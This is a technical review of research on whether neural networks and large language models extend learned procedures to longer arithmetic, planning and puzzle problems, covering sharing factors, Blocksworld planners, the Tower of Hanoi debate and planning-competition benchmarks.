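If the model learns one reusable step, examples of every length help teach it, and the factor is well above 1. A factor near 1 means the model learns each length more or less separately. A factor below 1 means training on some lengths interferes with learning others, so training a separate model for each length would take less data.

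The main task was to add a list of numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 5. With a chain of thought, a transformer needed 33 examples to learn lists of five numbers and 30 to learn lists of ten. If the other lengths are similar, separate models for each of the nine lengths from 2 to 10 would together need somewhat under 300 examples. A single model for all nine lengths needed about 1,100. Ebrahimi and colleagues report a sharing factor of 0.28.

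They compared transformers with two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a dense state-space model, both of which update a fixed-size memory after each number. Some models trained only on final answers. Others learned to write the running totals after reading the whole list (the chain-of-thought format), and the rest learned to give each total as soon as they read the corresponding number. The scores below are for lists twice the training length, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy.

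| Model | Training format | Sharing factor | Score at twice the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Final answer only | about 1 or lower | near 0 |
| Transformer | Chain of thought | 0.28 | near 0 |
| Transformer | Total beside each number | about 1 or lower | near 0 |
| LSTM | Final answer only | well above 1 | 0.93 |
| LSTM | Chain of thought | about 1 | 0.01 |
| LSTM | Total beside each number | well above 1 | 1.00 |
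| Dense state-space model | Final answer only | well above 1 | 1.00 |
| Dense state-space model | Chain of thought | about 1 | 0.00 |
| Dense state-space model | Total beside each number | well above 1 | 1.00 |

The models with high sharing factors are exactly those that extended beyond their training. The researchers found the same pattern on a task similar to the swap task, in which the models combined rearrangements of five objects.

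It may seem odd that transformers did so badly with a chain of thought, since every step is just adding the next number to the last total. But the model first has to find the next number, which is a different distance back for each length of list. This is probably why transformers learn a single length so easily and several lengths so poorly. (The index hints in the addition experiments solved a similar problem.)

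A developer could use the sharing factor to choose between designs or training formats before building anything large. It is less useful for judging a finished model, because measuring it requires training many new models from scratch. A length also counts as learned if any of 15 training runs succeeds, so the factor doesn't show whether a particular run was lucky or unlucky.

The sharing factor also does not predict how far a model will extend. On parity, an LSTM trained on final answers scored 1.00 at twice the training length when its training strings had up to 20 bits, but 0.02 when they had up to 30. The sharing factors came from shorter lists and do not predict this difference.

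### Right answers by another route

Liang and colleagues found that correct answers on slightly longer problems do not show that a trained model repeats the intended step. They trained looped transformers on several tasks, using only the final answers, and then checked whether the correct intermediate results appeared in the models' internal states.

In one task, the model gets a starting number and a list of multipliers. At each step, it should multiply the current number by the next multiplier, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number called the modulus. With a modulus of 50, a starting number of 3 and multipliers 7, 10 and 5, the results are 22, 21 and 6.

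Now suppose the model gets the first result wrong:

| Result of the first step | After multiplying by 10 and adding 1 | After multiplying by 5 and adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 (correct) | 21 | 6 |
| 7 | 21 | 6 |
| 8 | 31 | 6 |
| 40 | 1 | 6 |

The numbers 22 and 7 lead to the same result after one more step, and all possible first results do after two. If s is the first result, the next two steps give 5(10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6, which always leaves a remainder of 6. A model could ignore everything before the 10 and still get the right answer.

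An earlier result stops mattering once the product of the later multipliers is divisible by 50. If all multipliers from 0 to 49 are equally likely, this takes about nine steps on average. A 40-step problem is therefore usually no harder than a much shorter one for a model that exploits merging. With a prime modulus such as 11, different numbers never merge unless a multiplier is zero, so the model must track the result from the beginning.

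The models' successes fit this difference. A looped design that received the input again on every pass extended to longer problems for all five composite moduli tested, but for only one of the three primes. A design that received the input only once did so for four of the composites and none of the primes. With a modulus of 50, the first design answered longer problems correctly even though the intended intermediate results were hard to find in its internal states until the last few steps. With a modulus of 11, those results were readable through most of the calculation.

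Unlike the shortcuts that Yang and colleagues planted, merging is valid arithmetic at every length. The absence of the intended intermediate results therefore doesn't suggest that the model will fail on longer problems of the same kind. The risk is a change in the kind of problem. If every multiplier were odd and none were divisible by 5, nothing would merge with a modulus of 50, and a model that relied on merging might fail even at familiar lengths. Liang and colleagues did not test this.

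Before relying on a test of longer problems, a forecaster should check whether the extra steps require anything more from the model. The swap task is a strict test in this respect because every swap is reversible, so the same swap never turns two different arrangements into the same one.

Probing the model for intermediate results also helps, but a probe can miss a result stored in another form or find one the model can no longer use. In the graph task, researchers could still identify an early entity stored by one design 97% of the time after five extra passes. By then the model could hardly use it, and the model's probability of reaching the right next entity had fallen from 0.65 to 0.04.

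As with the Sokoban network, editing an intermediate result is a better check, preferably at a step beyond the training range. Liang and colleagues did this with a model of the same design, trained on up to 11 relations. When they replaced the entity at step 12, the model's top choice at step 13 followed from the replacement in 56% of cases.

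## Small models trained on planning problems of limited size

In the swap and arithmetic tasks, a model carries out steps it is given, whereas in planning it has to choose the steps itself. Researchers often study this with Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges numbered blocks on a table. The arm holds one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Given a starting arrangement and a goal, such as block 1 on block 2 and block 2 on block 3, the model must produce a valid plan.

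Putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up solves any Blocksworld problem in at most four actions per block. A model that learned this method could in principle work with any number of blocks, but one that memorized solutions could not, because the number of possible arrangements grows from 501 with five blocks to about 59 million with ten. The standard test is therefore to train a model on problems with a few blocks and test it on problems with more.

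Models fail this test for several reasons. They may mishandle the symbol for a block that never appeared in training, stop tracking the blocks' positions correctly, or make only legal moves but get no closer to the goal.

### Predicting a plan or the next state

Most planning models write out the whole plan as a list of actions. The list doesn't record the state after each action, such as where the blocks are, so the model has to work that out internally. The alternative is to have the model predict the next state and use a simple search to find a legal action that leads to it.

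Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, compared the two approaches. Their state-predicting system repeats four steps until it reaches the goal:

1. It describes the current state and the goal by counting how often certain local patterns of objects and facts occur.
2. A small trained model predicts what those counts will be after the next step of a good plan.
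3. An ordinary program uses the true rules to list every legal move and the state it would produce.
4. The program picks the move whose result is closest to the prediction, keeping up to three candidate plans going at once.

The list of counts is equally long for five blocks and for fifty, and it doesn't depend on what the blocks are called.

The researchers trained the models on very little data, with only nine problems for Blocksworld. The table shows success on larger problems for the best state predictor in each domain and for the best plan predictor, a transformer designed to ignore the order and names of objects.

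| Domain | Training size | Test size | Plan prediction | State prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4–7 blocks | 9–17 blocks | 13% | 50% |
| Gripper (carrying balls between rooms) | 2–8 balls | 12–42 balls | 79% | 42% |
| VisitAll (visiting every cell of a grid) | 1–16 cells | 24–121 cells | 64% | 100% |
| Logistics (delivering packages by truck and plane) | 1–5 goals | 7–15 goals | 0% | 0% |

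The paper also reports 25% for state prediction on Gripper. Two older plan predictors, PlanGPT and Plansformer, scored 0% on the larger problems in every domain, although Plansformer had trained only on Blocksworld.

State prediction did best in two domains, but no single version did well in every domain. The 50% and 100% scores come from a collection of decision trees that solved none of the larger Gripper problems. The Gripper score comes from a recurrent network that solved only 3% of the larger Blocksworld problems. A developer would not have known in advance which version to choose.

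It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from predicting states. Some could come from the program in step 3, which guarantees that every move is legal, although a version of PlanGPT restricted to legal moves still scored 0%. The results also depend heavily on how the state is described. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the pattern counts with a fixed slot for each object, state prediction fell to 0% on Blocksworld and at most 16% on VisitAll. They attribute the plan predictors' failures to "state drift", which means gradually losing track of the state, but they did not measure it.

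No learned planner solved any of the larger Logistics problems. Even Fast Downward, a standard hand-written planner, solved only 26% of them within a minute, though it was searching for the shortest plan, while the learned planners could give any valid one.

### Unfamiliar symbols

*Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) presents a planner that looks as if it should extend to problems of any size. A small transformer with roughly 12 million parameters runs in a loop. At each step it reads only the current state and the goal from an external memory, then writes the next actions and the resulting state back. Trained on 500 random Blocksworld problems for each number of blocks from 5 to 40, it solved every new test problem at those sizes. With only 30 training problems per size, it still solved 92% of the 40-block problems.

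However, all of those sizes were in the training distribution. When the researchers gave a block a number that had never appeared in training, planning failed, even though nothing else about the problem had changed. The model also failed on larger problems, because a 41st block needs a new number, which the model had never learned to use. Its perfect score at 40 blocks was therefore no evidence of how it would perform at 41.

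The same study tests whether symbols are the problem. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the planner failed mostly on unseen disk numbers or unseen positions in its memory, because it miscalculated which memory entry to read next. When Futuhi and Sturtevant used ordinary code for that arithmetic, the planner solved every size they tested. They suggest starting from a pretrained language model, which would already have seen larger numbers.

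A pretrained model can still depend heavily on how a problem is written. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 problems from ten planning domains. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from those domains. They then trained another version on problems where all actions, objects and properties had arbitrary names that changed from problem to problem. This version averaged 71.4%, but the effect varied widely by domain. The success rate fell from 98% to 0% in a domain called Maintenance and rose from 90% to 100% in Blocksworld.

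A third version wrote plans without time stamps and brackets, which carry no information about what to do. It averaged 72.2% overall and scored 4% on Blocksworld. The individual figures need some caution because each comes from a single training run, and even the original model's Blocksworld score went from 96% to 50% and back to 90% over three passes through the training data. But the lower averages suggest that part of the original model's skill depended on wording and layout.

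### Losing track of the state

Video models can show what happens when a planner does or doesn't follow the state step by step, since they solve a puzzle by generating a video of the solution. Many of them generate all the frames together, so an early frame need not be settled before the model starts on a later one. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ViDecide*, compared this with generating frames in order, each based on the frames before it. They trained models on Sokoban puzzles with up to three boxes and counted a solution only if every move followed the rules.

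| How the model generates the video | Trained sizes | 4 boxes | 5 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frames together | 51% | 0% | 2% |
| Eight frames at a time | 75% | 23% | 10% |
| One frame at a time | 83% | 51% | 37% |
| One frame at a time, plus corrective training | 91% | 74% | 54% |

The model that generated all frames together failed mostly by showing impossible moves, such as a box jumping or vanishing between frames that looked fine individually. Generating the frames in order largely fixed this, and it helped more on the larger puzzles than on familiar ones.

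For the corrective training, Zhang and colleagues collected the model's failed attempts, went back to a few steps before each failure and generated new continuations until some succeeded. They then trained the model to produce the successful move from the same random noise that had led to the bad one. This training also included 5,000 additional harder puzzles, so the corrections may not account for the whole gain. Even after the training, adding boxes reduced the model's success much more than the DRC network's.

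Generating one frame at a time does not help with every kind of extrapolation. In a robot version of Blocksworld with the places for blocks in a new 2×2 layout, the model that generated eight frames at a time solved 36% of the problems, the one that generated all frames together solved 14%, and the one that generated single frames solved only 4%. On robot tasks with familiar layouts, the eight-frame and single-frame models had scored 74% and 70%, so their scores there did not predict the large difference on the new layout.

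Futuhi and Sturtevant derive a formula for how losing the state affects long plans. Suppose a model makes an error with probability ε at each step and, once it has the wrong state, recovers with probability at most c per step. If p is the probability that the state is wrong now, the probability after the next step is at least

ε(1 − p) + (1 − c)p

Over many steps, the probability of being wrong settles at ε / (ε + c) or higher. If errors and recoveries are equally likely, at least half of long runs have the wrong state at any given time. If recovery is impossible, the probability approaches 1, as in the simplest forecast.

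They also argue that ε rises when the model reads its entire history, because irrelevant text takes up more of its attention. Their planner avoids this by reading only the current state. The proof assumes a transformer with one attention layer and treats irrelevant text as random noise, so it supports the design choice but can't be used to predict how quickly a real model will deteriorate.

### Legal moves that lead nowhere

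A model can learn the rules of a planning problem and still fail to solve it. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter language model on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. They used three sets of training plans: one from the planner Fast Downward, one from random walks, and one from random walks that never return to an earlier state. In a random walk, a program makes random legal moves, and the state it ends in becomes the goal.

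All three models were nearly perfect on new problems of the trained sizes, but they differed greatly on larger ones:

| Training plans | Goals reached, 3–5 blocks | 6 blocks | 7 blocks | 8 blocks | 9 blocks | 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks without returns | 99% | 53% | 28% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 59% | 31% | 14% | 6% | 6% |

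The model trained on ordinary random walks reached no goals on the larger problems, although between 51% and 72% of its plans at each size contained only legal moves. The other two models produced plans with illegal moves more often at almost every size, but they reached far more goals.

Emami and colleagues trained probes to tell from the models' internal activations whether a next move was legal. For all three models, the probes were almost perfectly accurate at the trained sizes and stayed accurate with six to ten blocks, so the activations still contained information about legality on larger problems. Probe accuracy did not predict planning success, which ranged from 0% to 59% with six blocks. It also did not predict whether a model would use the information. On larger problems, the random-walk model's output probabilities no longer separated legal moves from illegal ones, although its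 activations still did.

Another measure of rule knowledge ranked the models in the opposite order from their performance on larger problems. At the trained sizes, the researchers checked how often each model gave every legal next move a higher probability than every illegal one. The model trained on random walks did so in 80% of cases, the model trained on walks without returns in 36%, and the model trained on Fast Downward's plans in 9%. This order makes sense because a good planner should put nearly all its probability on a useful move and doesn't need to rank the other legal moves above illegal ones.

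The probe results have other limits. The researchers probed only plans in which every move was legal, which leaves out many of the failures on larger problems. They also did not test whether altering the activations changed the models' moves. Legality is also only part of the state. Even at the trained sizes, similar probes decoded poorly which block was on which, although they decoded perfectly whether the arm was empty.

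Random walks taught little about reaching goals, perhaps because a model could do well by learning short routes between familiar states, without learning how to work toward a distant goal. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. With three to five blocks there are exactly 1,013 possible states, counting those in which the arm holds a block, and the full set of random-walk plans contained 1,013 different goals. The training data therefore covered essentially every state before the researchers cut it down to match the size of the Fast Downward set.

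Belcamino and colleagues found a similar failure when they changed the domain instead of the number of objects. Their fine-tuned model solved none of 500 problems from Rover and Briefcase, two domains it had not trained on. It wrote actions in the correct form and rarely attempted an impossible one, but it mostly looped or wandered without approaching the goal.

They also tried reinforcement learning, with a plan-checking program supplying the rewards. A plan that reached the goal earned 1 point, and a legal plan that missed it earned 0.1. This version averaged 78.1% on the ten training domains but scored 0% on the two new ones. A fine-tuned model can therefore score about 80% on familiar domains and still fail completely on a new one, though a test of one small model on two new domains can't establish that such models never transfer planning skill.

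### Whether transformers can learn to search

Reaching a distant goal often takes search, so it matters whether transformers can learn a search procedure from examples. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find paths through graphs (networks of points joined by one-way links), generating as much training data as they needed.

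With a well-chosen training distribution, the models learned to search. The model keeps a set of reachable points for every point, and each layer enlarges these sets in parallel by combining them. If A's set includes B, and B's set includes C, the model can add C to A's set. The search distance can therefore grow exponentially with the number of layers, but a fixed number of layers still limits it.

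The task became harder for the models to learn as the graphs got larger, and neither adding parameters nor having the model write out its search steps solved this. The obstacle was therefore learning the procedure on large graphs, even when the training data included such graphs.

Futuhi and Sturtevant have since had more success by moving the memory outside the model. They trained their small transformer to carry out depth-first search, which follows one path until it reaches a dead end and then backs up to the last untried branch. An external stack stores the untried branches, so the model only has to list the possible next squares. The model completed all 150 test searches on both 11×11 and 21×21 mazes, and 149 of 150 on 31×31 mazes. As with their Blocksworld planner, the training data included all of these sizes.

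The searching model did not work on open maps, where several routes can lead to the same square. This is partly because its procedure keeps no record of visited squares, so it can keep returning to the same ones. The training mazes, like DT-Net's, had no loops, so this weakness never showed up in training.

### A strategy that disappears on harder problems

A model may also learn a good method but stop using it when problems get harder. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) gives a clear example from a task that makes the model's strategy easy to see, though the task is not planning. The model reads the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, then has to find several inputs that produce a given output.

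Suppose the function replaces each digit with its distance from the next, wrapping round at the end, and the required output is 22. One strategy, which the paper calls derivation, is to work out that the two digits must differ by 2 and write down 20, 31 and 42. The other, enumeration, is to guess whole strings and check them one by one.

Pang and Wang trained a seven-billion-parameter language model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for correct answers. On new functions whose outputs were the same lengths as in training, it was right about 91% of the time and used derivation in 85% of its responses. On three harder sets of problems, it used derivation in less than 50% of its responses. Its accuracy was only 6% on the hardest set, which used functions whose output is longer or shorter than the input. In most failures, the model kept guessing until it ran out of space.

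Adding an equal share of problems with only one correct answer to the training data helped, which is surprising because the test problems all asked for several answers. Over three training runs, this raised the average use of derivation on the hardest set from 48% to 93%, and accuracy from 5% to 22%. Adding more varied functions with several answers did not have this effect.

Single-answer problems make guessing less profitable. In the example above, 16 of the 100 possible two-digit inputs give the output 22, so a random guess works about one time in six. If the function instead reverses the digits and adds 1 to each, only one input in 100 works. The information needed to find an answer is

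log₂(possible inputs / correct inputs)

which is 2.6 bits for the first function and 6.6 bits for the second. Derivation rules out many inputs at each step, while enumeration rules out only one. Pang and Wang argue that reinforcement learning therefore favors derivation more strongly when correct answers are rare. In support of this, derivation also became more common when they shortened the space for reasoning or added restrictions on the digits.

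The improved model used derivation, the right strategy, on nearly all of the hardest problems but still got more than three quarters of them wrong. Training with three single-answer problems for every ordinary one made the model use derivation even more often but lowered its accuracy. It made more calculation errors and sometimes gave too few answers, probably because it had less practice at finding several.

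The original and improved models both scored 91% to 92% at the trained difficulty, so accuracy there would not have revealed the difference between them. On the harder problems, a probe of the original model's internal activations could partly predict its strategy before it had written any reasoning. The probe could do this for the improved model only after that model had worked through the function's code. The original model may therefore have been choosing a strategy before analysing the problem, although the researchers did not test this by changing the activations.

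## Frontier language models on the Tower of Hanoi and planning-competition tasks

In the Blocksworld experiments with small models, researchers chose the problem sizes used in training, so they knew when a test exceeded those sizes. Outsiders can't know this for frontier language models (the most capable available at a given time), but they can still make a puzzle larger until a model fails. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with leading models of early 2025 and suggested that the failures might point to a barrier for the whole approach. This was in effect a prediction about later models, which researchers have since been able to test.

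### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple studied reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, compared DeepSeek-R1 with its standard counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They chose four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Accuracy near zero at about |
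|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat | grows roughly in line with N | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
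| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack | grows roughly in line with N | 30 blocks |

In River Crossing, an actor may not be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present, because agents might poach each other's clients.

Each model had about 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked the moves in order, and a single illegal move failed the attempt. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on the largest.

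Reasoning effort, measured as the number of tokens a model wrote while thinking, rose with puzzle size at first. It then fell as the puzzles approached the size at which the model's accuracy collapsed, even though the model was still well below its token limit. The fall was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Another test included a procedure for solving each puzzle in the prompt. On both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. This is surprising for the Tower of Hanoi, where the procedure specifies every move, but less so for Checker Jumping, where the procedure was a trial-and-error search that left the model with nearly all the work of finding a solution.

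Shojaee and colleagues concluded that "current approaches may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The wording is cautious, but if the barriers come from the approach, later models built the same way should face them too.

### What the arithmetic predicts

A Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves to solve. The solver moves the top N − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the N − 1 back on top of it, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one.

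This makes the puzzle a harsh test of reliability. The table uses the simplest forecast, which assumes that every move has the same, independent chance of error. The last column uses the per-move accuracy that would give 18.2% success at 8 disks, the rate Shojaee and colleagues measured for DeepSeek-R1.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.33% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 81% |
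| 7 | 127 | 88% | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 did much worse than a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would have done, and its success collapsed at 9 disks. But a model can get more than 99% of its moves right and still collapse there. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, the most likely result of 25 attempts is no successes. The sharp drop is therefore not evidence of a barrier.

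The forecast does fail to predict where the errors occur. In 8-disk puzzles, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. A constant error rate of about 2% per move would produce this, but it would also imply 53% success on 5 disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect.

The first 31 moves of the shortest 8-disk solution carry the five smallest disks to another peg, which is the same task as the 5-disk puzzle. Move 32 moves the sixth disk, and moves 33 to 63 carry the five smallest disks again. The typical first error falls in this second transfer, which is odd because the model solves the 5-disk puzzle almost perfectly on its own. Models that got past move 100 with 10 disks also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12, although the early moves are equally simple in both.

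The error rate seems to depend on the size of the whole puzzle as well as on the current move. Liang and colleagues found something similar in looped transformers, where adding later steps made the model worse at earlier ones, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism causes the errors here.

### Output limits and sampling

Lawsen (2025) replied in June with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment arguing that the collapse came mainly from how the researchers had designed the tests. Alex Lawsen is the only listed author, but according to the comment's notes, the AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing and was kept off the author list by the preprint server's rules. An early version also wrongly assumed that models write out the full move list at every stage of their reasoning, and it misstated the number of tokens per move. The comment therefore needs some care as a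 source, but several of its claims can be checked independently, and those are worth using.

One claim was that long solutions don't fit within a model's output limit. At Lawsen's corrected figure of about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. The limit can't explain a collapse at 8 or 9 disks, as the corrected comment acknowledges. (In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the tests with more than 12 disks.)

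Lawsen then argued that models stop early to keep their answers from getting too long, and quoted an output in which one did so. This probably explains some failures on large puzzles. But a list of moves cut short for length would be correct up to the point where it stops, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves a fifth of the way through.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks, so long answers were not the whole problem. The test is imperfect because a model that starts in the middle of a solution has to work out where it is. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with trouble starting at 4 disks. The pair mostly made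 legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal, much like the small Blocksworld model trained on random walks.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk puzzle, instead of the 32,767 moves. The models usually got this right in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for a reliable success rate. Shojaee and colleagues replied that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about whether a model can carry out the steps. The program is the better answer for somebody who wants the puzzle solved, and a developer who allowed tools would never have seen the collapse. However, only the move list tests how long a model can follow a procedure without making a mistake.

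Another possible cause of the failures was random sampling. A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed, so it has many chances to pick a wrong token when writing a long list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes it take the most probable token every time. It did slightly worse, failing at 8 disks and at 4 blocks in Blocks World, where its accuracy with sampling had been 18.2% and 44.1%, respectively.

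This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but errors could still accumulate, because the model's most probable token can be wrong and a longer list of moves gives it more chances to make that mistake. The Tower of Hanoi also has only one starting position for each number of disks. Without sampling, the model should give much the same answer every time, so the temperature-zero result at each size is close to a single attempt.

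### Impossible river crossings

Lawsen's strongest objection was that the original study counted unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as model failures. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases in the revised version, but pointed out that the models had mostly collapsed already at three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves.

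Dellibarda Varela and colleagues state that a boat for four or more people can carry any number of pairs across, while a boat for k people, where k is at most 3, can carry up to 2k − 1 pairs. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable cases, with ten attempts at each. It had little difficulty with a two-person boat and reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat. Its worst results came with five pairs and a three-person boat.

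The puzzle can be simpler with 100 pairs than with five. With a four-person boat, two pairs row across, one pair rows back to fetch the next, and these two steps repeat until everyone is across. Every actor stays with the right agent, so no crossing can break the rule. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings. With five pairs and a three-person boat, the puzzle is barely solvable, and very few sequences of crossings work.

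The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how far a model extrapolates unless the boat stays the same size, and even then the number of moves doesn't capture the difficulty. The original study's three-pair puzzle used a two-person boat, so it was also at the edge of solvability. This probably explains part of why the same model could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, a contrast that puzzled Shojaee and colleagues. They suggested that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, and both explanations may be right.

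Lawsen raised a similar problem with Blocks World, where the prompt asked for the shortest solution but the checker accepted any valid one. A valid solution is easy to find by putting every block on the table and then building the target stacks, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large puzzle.

### Planning-competition tasks

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025; revised in 2026 to include newer models) reports a much broader test. It used 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, where researchers enter hand-written planning programs. The tasks covered the same range of sizes as the competition's. Those in Blocksworld had from 5 to 477 blocks, whereas the Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench, a common test of language models, have at most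 5 blocks and 16 steps.

Each model received the task in PDDL, the formal language that planning programs use to describe objects, actions and goals. It also received two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes to avoid. It had one attempt and no tools, and a separate program checked its whole plan. The planning programs had 30 minutes per task on one processor core. Any valid plan counted, regardless of length.

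The strongest of these programs, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The table also gives the results of a second test, in which Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, properties and objects with random strings, a change that does not affect planning programs.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled |
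|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting samples on a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
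| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro rivals the planning program Scorpion Maidu, but its overall lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions many times. On the other six domains combined, Gemini solved 156 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. Gemini was far behind on Rovers. Scorpion Maidu also used a tiny fraction of the computing power, often finishing within seconds.

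For the 2025 prediction, however, comparing model generations matters more than comparing models with planning programs. Of the 360 tasks, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 and GPT-5 solved 205. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still work by writing out a chain of thought, and neither could use a planner or run code in these tests.

Several of the plans also exceeded 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a Miconic task, which involves running an elevator. At the error rate of 0.67% per move that fits DeepSeek-R1's Tower of Hanoi result, a plan of that length would be correct about once in 100,000 attempts. The comparison is rough because Miconic is more forgiving, but no plausible difference between the tasks would explain so large a gap in reliability.

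In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the general method of first putting every block on the table. It failed on 11 of the 45 tasks, possibly including the largest, which had 477 blocks.

### Scrambled names

The scrambled tasks test whether a model does well because words like "truck" and "deliver" suggest what to do. Older models relied heavily on these cues. GPT-4.1 went from solving 20 tasks to none, and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer.

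A model might still recognise a domain after its words are scrambled. For example, a grid on which one thing pushes another is recognisably Sokoban, whatever the things are called. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four scrambled domains.

After scrambling, the model solved seven fewer tasks both in the four domains it failed to recognise (134, down from 141) and in the four it recognised (97, down from 104). In the unrecognised domains, it lost four tasks in Childsnack and one in each of the others. If its success depended on recalling a familiar domain, scrambling should have hurt it most where it failed to recognise the domain.

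This is good evidence that the skill does not depend on familiar names, although a model may draw on similar problems from its training without mentioning them in its reasoning. The results for single domains are also noisy, because each model tried each task only once. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with scrambled names than with ordinary ones, and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, did the same in Blocksworld.

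Reasoning effort also followed a different pattern than it did on the 2025 puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more on the scrambled tasks than on the ordinary ones, in some cases up to its limit of 65,536 tokens, so a harder problem doesn't always make a model stop reasoning early. But scrambling makes a task harder without making it larger, so effort may still fall on very large puzzles.

### Uneven results in 2026

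Other tests of recent models give much less consistent results. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built a system in which a language model translates a problem into PDDL and a planning program solves it. For comparison, they had the models solve the problems unaided. On four sets of problems from PlanBench, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97% and 99%, while GPT-5.4 scored between 7% and 49%.

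The most likely explanation for GPT-5.4's low scores is that it ran with settings that gave it little room to reason, since the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the same four sets. The scores therefore don't show that GPT-5.4 can't plan. With the planning program attached, it reached 100% on three of the sets and 90% on the other, so it could describe the problems correctly. The scores are also approximate, because another language model graded the answers, and repeated gradings of the same answers differed by up to 12 percentage points.

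In the same study, an unaided GPT-5-mini solved 73% of Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing size when instructed to find the shortest solutions. This figure is an average over sizes, so it doesn't show the size at which accuracy now collapses. On Sokoban levels with a corridor of length 90 to 100, GPT-5 solved 34% and Gemini 3 Flash 76%. These levels, like the zig-zag levels the DRC network failed to solve, are difficult more for their length than for the ingenuity they require.

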